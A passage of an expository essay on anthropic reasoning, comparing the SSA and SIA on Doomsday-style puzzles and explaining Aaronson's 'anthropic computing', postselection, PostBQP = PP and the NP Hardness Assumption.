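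After discussing the puzzle with Aaronson by email, Van Horn concluded instead that the Dice Room is a poor model of extinction. The madman takes his victims from a population that exists anyway, so if he stops early, the people he hasn't taken are still alive outside the room. But if humanity dies out early, later generations never exist.

Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, had already shown why such outsiders matter. Suppose 1,000 people exist, and a coin toss then adds ten more on heads or one more on tails. If you learn that you are one of the people added, heads becomes about ten times as likely as tails, because the added people make up about 1 per cent of the population on heads and 0.1 per cent on tails. The SSA alone is enough to reach this conclusion. In the Dice Room, the outsiders are the people the madman never reaches, and being in the room is evidence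 of a long game because they exist. The total population is the same however the dice fall, so the SSA and the SIA agree.

In Van Horn's replacement, each generation is ten times as large as the one before and has a 1/36 chance of being the last. You are chosen at random from everyone who will ever live, and there are no outsiders. This is like a version of the Shooting Room that Bartha and Hitchcock mention, in which the executioner rolls all the dice beforehand and arranges the queue so that George is certain to play. George then learns nothing about the length of the game from being in it, and he should expect to die.

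Suppose you know which generation you are in, as we do. Under the SSA, compare the possibility that yours is the last generation with the possibility that there will be exactly one more. The second needs your generation to survive, which multiplies its weight by 35/36. It also makes the total population about ten times larger, so your chance of being in this generation is about a tenth of what it would otherwise be. Each further generation multiplies the weight by the same two factors:

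- Relative weights: 1, (35/36)/10, ((35/36)/10)², …
- Their sum: 1 / (1 − (35/36)/10)
- P(yours is the last generation) = 1 − (35/36)/10, or about 0.90

For the first few generations the figure is slightly higher, because the total doesn't yet grow by exactly ten.

The 9/10 is back, and this time the arithmetic is correct. But the figure depends mainly on how fast the generations grow, and very little on the danger. If the risk were one in a million instead of 1/36, the formula would give 0.9000001, as long as nothing else could stop the growth. If each generation were only twice as large as the last, the original risk of 1/36 would give about 0.51. A believer in the SSA must therefore expect a one-in-a-million accident in her own generation because later generations would be so large, which is the same kind of prediction as Adelstein's 47.

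The SIA multiplies the probability of each possibility by its total population. This cancels the factor of a tenth for each extra generation and leaves weights of 1, 35/36, (35/36)² and so on, which add up to 36, so the probability that yours is the last generation is 1/36. The same cancellation occurs with Doom Soon and Doom Late, and Bartha and Hitchcock find it in simple cases in a companion paper, *No One Knows the Date or the Hour* (1999).

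Doing this in two steps is a problem because nothing offsets the SIA's boost for population before you know your generation. Each additional generation multiplies the population by about 10 and the probability by 35/36, so the weights grow by a factor of about 9.7 each time and have no finite sum. Aaronson notes that the SIA makes mathematical sense only if the expected population is finite, and here it is infinite. If the population is capped, the sum is finite and the SIA works at both steps. Without a cap, the SIA gives you no probabilities until you know which generation you are in.

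## Anthropic computing: what conditioning on survival would let a computer do

In the earlier puzzles, you used your existence as evidence about a coin, a theory of physics or the future of humanity. Aaronson also considers using it to solve a hard computational problem. He coined the term "anthropic computing" for computation in which the probability of your existence may depend on the computer's output. The idea led him to a theorem about quantum computers and to an argument about which kinds of anthropic reasoning can be valid.

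### Hard problems and 3SAT

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it takes at most cn^k steps on an input of n bits, for some constants c and k. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that such algorithms can solve. Aaronson admits that an algorithm taking n^10,000 steps would be hopeless in practice and that one taking 1.00000001^n steps would be fine, but he finds that most real problems fall clearly on one side or the other.

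The class NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying every group. The general version of this problem is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP.

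3SAT is the standard example. You are given a formula made of clauses joined by AND, where each clause is an OR of three variables or their negations, such as (x OR y OR NOT z). The problem is to decide whether you can set the variables to true or false so that the whole formula is true. With 20 variables there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 assignments to try, and with 100 there are more than 10^30.

According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every algorithm for 3SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, where n is now the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm's running time is a polynomial multiplied by 2^O(n log log n / √log n). The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but the algorithm is still far from polynomial time. The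 AI company Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both algorithms can also count a formula's solutions.

So 3SAT is easier than many theorists believed, but P versus NP, the question of whether NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms, was still open in December 2026. OpenAI's algorithm also doesn't help with formulas of a practical size. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses.

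### Keeping only the runs you survive

Postselection means discarding every run of a computation in which a chosen event does not occur and reading the answer only from the runs that remain. In Aaronson's thought experiment, a computer randomly guesses an assignment to a formula's variables, and the observer survives only if the guess satisfies the formula. Any surviving observer therefore sees a correct answer. Aaronson notes that most of us don't accept conditioning on our own survival as a rule for making decisions, because we have to take into account the possibility that our choices will kill us. He asks which problems a computer could solve if discarding runs took no extra time.

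If the formula has no solution, no run survives. To fix this, Aaronson adds a dummy outcome, which the computer picks with a tiny probability and which the observer always survives. For 20 variables and one solution, with a dummy probability of 2^-40:

- P(correct guess) ≈ 2^-20, or about 1 in a million
- P(dummy) = 2^-40, or about 1 in a trillion
- P(correct guess | survival) ≈ 2^-20 / (2^-20 + 2^-40), or about 0.999999

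If there is no solution, every surviving run shows the dummy. A survivor who sees the dummy can therefore conclude that the formula almost certainly has no solution.

Postselection would make repeated runs unnecessary. An ordinary computer can get the same result by repeating the procedure until a run qualifies, but that takes about a million runs on average if there is one solution and about a trillion if there is none. For 100 variables and one solution, it takes about 10^30 runs.

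### How much a classical computer would gain

BPP is the class of problems that a computer with random bits can solve in polynomial time, with at least a 2/3 chance of being right on each input. PostBPP adds postselection, which means the computer can discard runs and has to be right at least 2/3 of the time only among those it keeps. The chance of keeping a run can be tiny as long as it isn't zero.

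PostBPP is equal to an older class called BPPpath. In BPPpath the computer discards nothing, but its sequences of coin flips can have different lengths, and every complete sequence counts equally. It can therefore imitate postselection by flipping extra coins in the runs that postselection would keep, so that their sequences far outnumber the rest. In the 20-variable example, leaving out the dummy, the computer stops after a wrong guess but flips 40 more coins after the right one. The right guess then accounts for about a trillion sequences and the wrong guesses for about a million. Conversely, a computer with postselection can imitate BPPpath by discarding most of the runs that end in short sequences, so that every sequence counts equally.

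The survival algorithm shows that PostBPP contains NP. PostBPP is probably larger than NP, because swapping "yes" and "no" in the definition of PostBPP doesn't change the class, and nobody knows whether that is true of NP. But PostBPP lies inside the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes built up from NP by allowing more alternations of "there is" and "for all".

PostBPP also lies inside PP, the class of problems that come down to whether at least half of all possible solutions are correct. You can convert a PostBPP computation into such a problem by counting two votes for the answer of each run you keep, and one "yes" and one "no" for each run you discard. The votes from discarded runs cancel out, so the overall majority matches the majority of the kept runs.

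### Why quantum postselection gives PP

BQP is the class of problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with the same 2/3 reliability. PostBQP adds postselection on a measurement. Aaronson proved in *Quantum Computing, Postselection, and Probabilistic Polynomial-Time* that PostBQP equals PP.

Half of the proof, that PP contains PostBQP, was mostly known already. The probability of any result from a quantum computer is a sum of exponentially many positive and negative terms. A PP computation can compare two such sums, and it handles postselection by leaving out the terms for discarded outcomes.

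The other half is to show that a quantum computer with postselection can solve any PP problem. Suppose a function f outputs 0 or 1 for each of 2^n inputs, and let s be the number of inputs for which it outputs 1. The computer has to decide whether s is at least half of 2^n. Aaronson adds padding to make sure s is above zero.

A qubit, the quantum version of a bit, has an amplitude for |0⟩ and an amplitude for |1⟩. The squares of the amplitudes are the probabilities of measuring 0 and 1. In this proof the amplitudes are real numbers, so you can picture the state as an arrow of length 1, with |0⟩ on the horizontal axis and |1⟩ on the vertical. A Hadamard gate changes amplitudes a and b into (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The proof then goes as follows:

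1. Prepare an equal combination of all the inputs, each stored with its value of f. Apply a Hadamard gate to every input qubit and keep only the runs in which they all read 0. The qubit that held the value of f now has amplitudes proportional to 2^n − s and s.
2. Add a control qubit with positive amplitudes α and β. Apply a Hadamard gate to the first qubit only in the part of the state where the control is 1.
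3. Keep only the runs in which the first qubit reads 1. The control qubit now has amplitudes proportional to αs and β(2^n − 2s)/√2.

The amplitude αs is always positive. The other amplitude is positive if s is below half of 2^n, and zero or negative otherwise, so its sign gives the answer. But this amplitude may be too small to detect. Suppose n is 20 and s is 524,287, one short of half. With α = β, the amplitudes are in the ratio 524,287 to 1.4, so the arrow is almost indistinguishable from the arrow for s = 524,288, which lies exactly on the horizontal axis.

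Aaronson tries β/α = 2^i for every whole number i from −n to n. If both amplitudes are positive, repeatedly doubling the ratio turns the arrow from near the horizontal axis to near the vertical one. At some point the arrow must pass close enough to |+⟩, the diagonal arrow with equal amplitudes, that their overlap (the cosine of the angle between them) is above 0.985. In the example this happens at β/α = 2^18, where the amplitudes are in the ratio 524,287 to about 370,728.

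If s is at least half of 2^n, the arrow never enters the quadrant that contains |+⟩, and the overlap is at most 1/√2. The chance that a measurement finds |+⟩ is the square of the overlap, so either some ratio gives |+⟩ about 97 per cent of the time, or no ratio gives it more than 50 per cent of the time. Aaronson repeats the procedure n times for each ratio, or 820 runs in total when n is 20, and the chance of a mistake shrinks exponentially as n grows.

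Postselection matters most in step 3. At β/α = 2^18, the first qubit reads 1 only about once in 92 billion attempts, and without postselection a quantum computer would have to keep trying until it got that result. Step 1 hardly needs postselection, since the required outcome would occur at least a quarter of the time without it.

PP appears to be much larger than PostBPP. Seinosuke Toda proved that a polynomial-time computer with instant answers to PP problems could solve everything in the polynomial hierarchy. *A sharp interaction-degree threshold for simulating QAOA* (2026) shows, as part of another proof, that if PostBPP contained PP, the hierarchy would collapse to its third level. Most theorists doubt that the hierarchy collapses.

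Nobody has proved that any of these classes is larger than P. In November 2026, Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits that only add and multiply. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this doesn't separate the ordinary classes, because algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't change the relations between the classes either.

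### A short proof of an old theorem

The theorem also has a use outside anthropics. John Gill defined PP in 1972 and asked whether it is closed under intersection, meaning that whenever two problems are in PP, the problem of deciding whether both answers are "yes" is also in PP. Eighteen years later, Richard Beigel, Nick Reingold and Daniel Spielman proved that it is.

Counting how often two PP computations output "yes" together doesn't establish whether each does so in more than half its runs. If each outputs "yes" in barely more than half its runs, the correct answer is "yes", but both do so in only about a quarter of joint runs. If one always outputs "yes" and the other does so 40 per cent of the time, both do so in 40 per cent of joint runs, but the correct answer is "no" because the second falls short of half.

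PostBQP doesn't have this problem, because its computations are right at least 2/3 of the time in the runs they keep, and repeating them makes mistakes rarer. You run both computations, keep only the runs in which both postselections succeed, and answer "yes" only if both computations do. PostBQP is therefore closed under intersection, and since it equals PP, so is PP. *Modifications of Quantum Computation and Adaptive Queries to PP* (2025) calls this proof much simpler than the original, which used approximations by rational functions.

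The method doesn't work if the second problem depends on the answer to the first. The first answer always has a tiny chance of being wrong, and the second postselection might discard nearly all the runs in which that answer was right.

### Adam and Eve, and a trillion copies

Aaronson's Adam and Eve puzzle uses the Doomsday Argument to do computation. Adam and Eve, the first two people, want to solve a 3SAT formula with n variables. They pick an assignment at random, having firmly decided to have no children if it satisfies the formula. If it doesn't, they will have children, and eventually 2^(2n) descendants.

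Suppose there is exactly one solution. Under the SSA, they compare how well failure and success fit with their being the first two people:

- Weight of failure ≈ 1 × 2/2^(2n) = 2^(1−2n)
- Weight of success = 2^-n × 1 = 2^-n
- Odds of failure to success ≈ 2^(1−n)

With 20 variables, the odds of success are about 524,000 to 1 in favor, so they should be almost certain their random guess will be right. To cover formulas with no solution, they could add a dummy outcome here too, such as a one-in-a-billion chance of staying childless whatever they guess. The SIA cancels the reduced probability of being early, as it does in the Doomsday Argument, so failure is again about a million times as likely as success.

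In his 2006 Stanford talk, Aaronson described another example in which the SIA seems to solve the problem. You guess an assignment, do nothing if it is wrong, and make 2^(2n) exact copies of yourself if it is right. Making so many copies need not take exponential time, because each copy can make more copies. Aaronson adds that the copies would never run out of room in a universe whose expansion is accelerating.

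With 20 variables and one solution, the right guess has a probability of 2^-20 but leads to about 2^40 people. If you might be any of them, the odds under the SIA are about a million to one that the guess was right. Under the SSA, they remain about a million to one against, provided that only one outcome happens. Aaronson uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every outcome happens in some branch. A person drawn at random from all the branches could then be more likely to be one of the copies, even without the SIA.

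The survival algorithm works like PostBPP, which discards the failures, while the copying example works like BPPpath, which outnumbers them.

### The NP Hardness Assumption

Aaronson proposes that no physical process can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time, and that physicists should treat this as a principle like the Second Law of Thermodynamics. He calls it the NP Hardness Assumption. In his version with definite numbers, no physical procedure can reliably determine within 10^80 seconds whether a graph of 10^8 points contains 10^7 points that are all connected to one another.

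Part of the assumption is mathematical and would be false if P = NP. The rest is physical, and there is some evidence for it. For example, a quantum computer that can only test possible solutions, without using the structure of the problem, still needs about 2^(n/2) steps to search 2^n possible solutions, which is far fewer than 2^n steps but still exponential in n.

Aaronson had already used this kind of reasoning in physics. In quantum mechanics, you get a probability by squaring an amplitude. He showed that if the rule used any other fixed power, quantum computers could simulate postselection and solve PP problems in polynomial time. If such power seems implausible, that may help explain why the rule is a square. He applies the same argument to anthropics: if the NP Hardness Assumption is true, no version of the anthropic principle that allows arbitrary conditioning on your own existence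 can be valid. This does not affect ordinary selection effects, such as the explanation for the Earth's distance from the Sun.

But having a high probability for the right answer is different from having a computer that finds it. In a million universes, each with its own Adam and Eve and the same 20-variable formula with one solution, about one couple would guess correctly on average. The others would fail, although each couple who trusted the SSA was 99.9998 per cent sure of success. A defender of the SSA can reply that if all these universes exist, the random draw has to include everyone in them. A couple who know that they are the first in their universe should then give themselves the ordinary chance of about one in a million. This reply works when there are many couples, but under the SSA, a couple who are the only one must still expect to succeed, though they are making the same kind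 of guess.

The copying example has a similar problem. In a million attempts, about one succeeds and creates a trillion people who know the right answer, so nearly everyone who exists afterwards knows it. But someone who starts the procedure still has only a one in a million chance of success. The SIA gives the same probability before the guess, because you know then that you are the original, and this cancels the boost for the larger population just as knowing that you have an early birth rank does. The boost remains only when you might be one of the copies.

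None of these procedures violates the NP Hardness Assumption, which concerns whether someone who chooses a problem can expect to receive the answer. In the survival algorithm, almost everyone who chooses a problem never receives one. But Aaronson's argument does succeed against anyone who treats these probabilities as forecasts of what they will experience. They would have to expect to solve NP-complete problems efficiently, so they must either stop treating the probabilities as forecasts or reject the NP Hardness Assumption. The argument doesn't settle the choice between the SSA and the SIA, since Adam and Eve are a problem for the SSA and the copies are a problem for the SIA.
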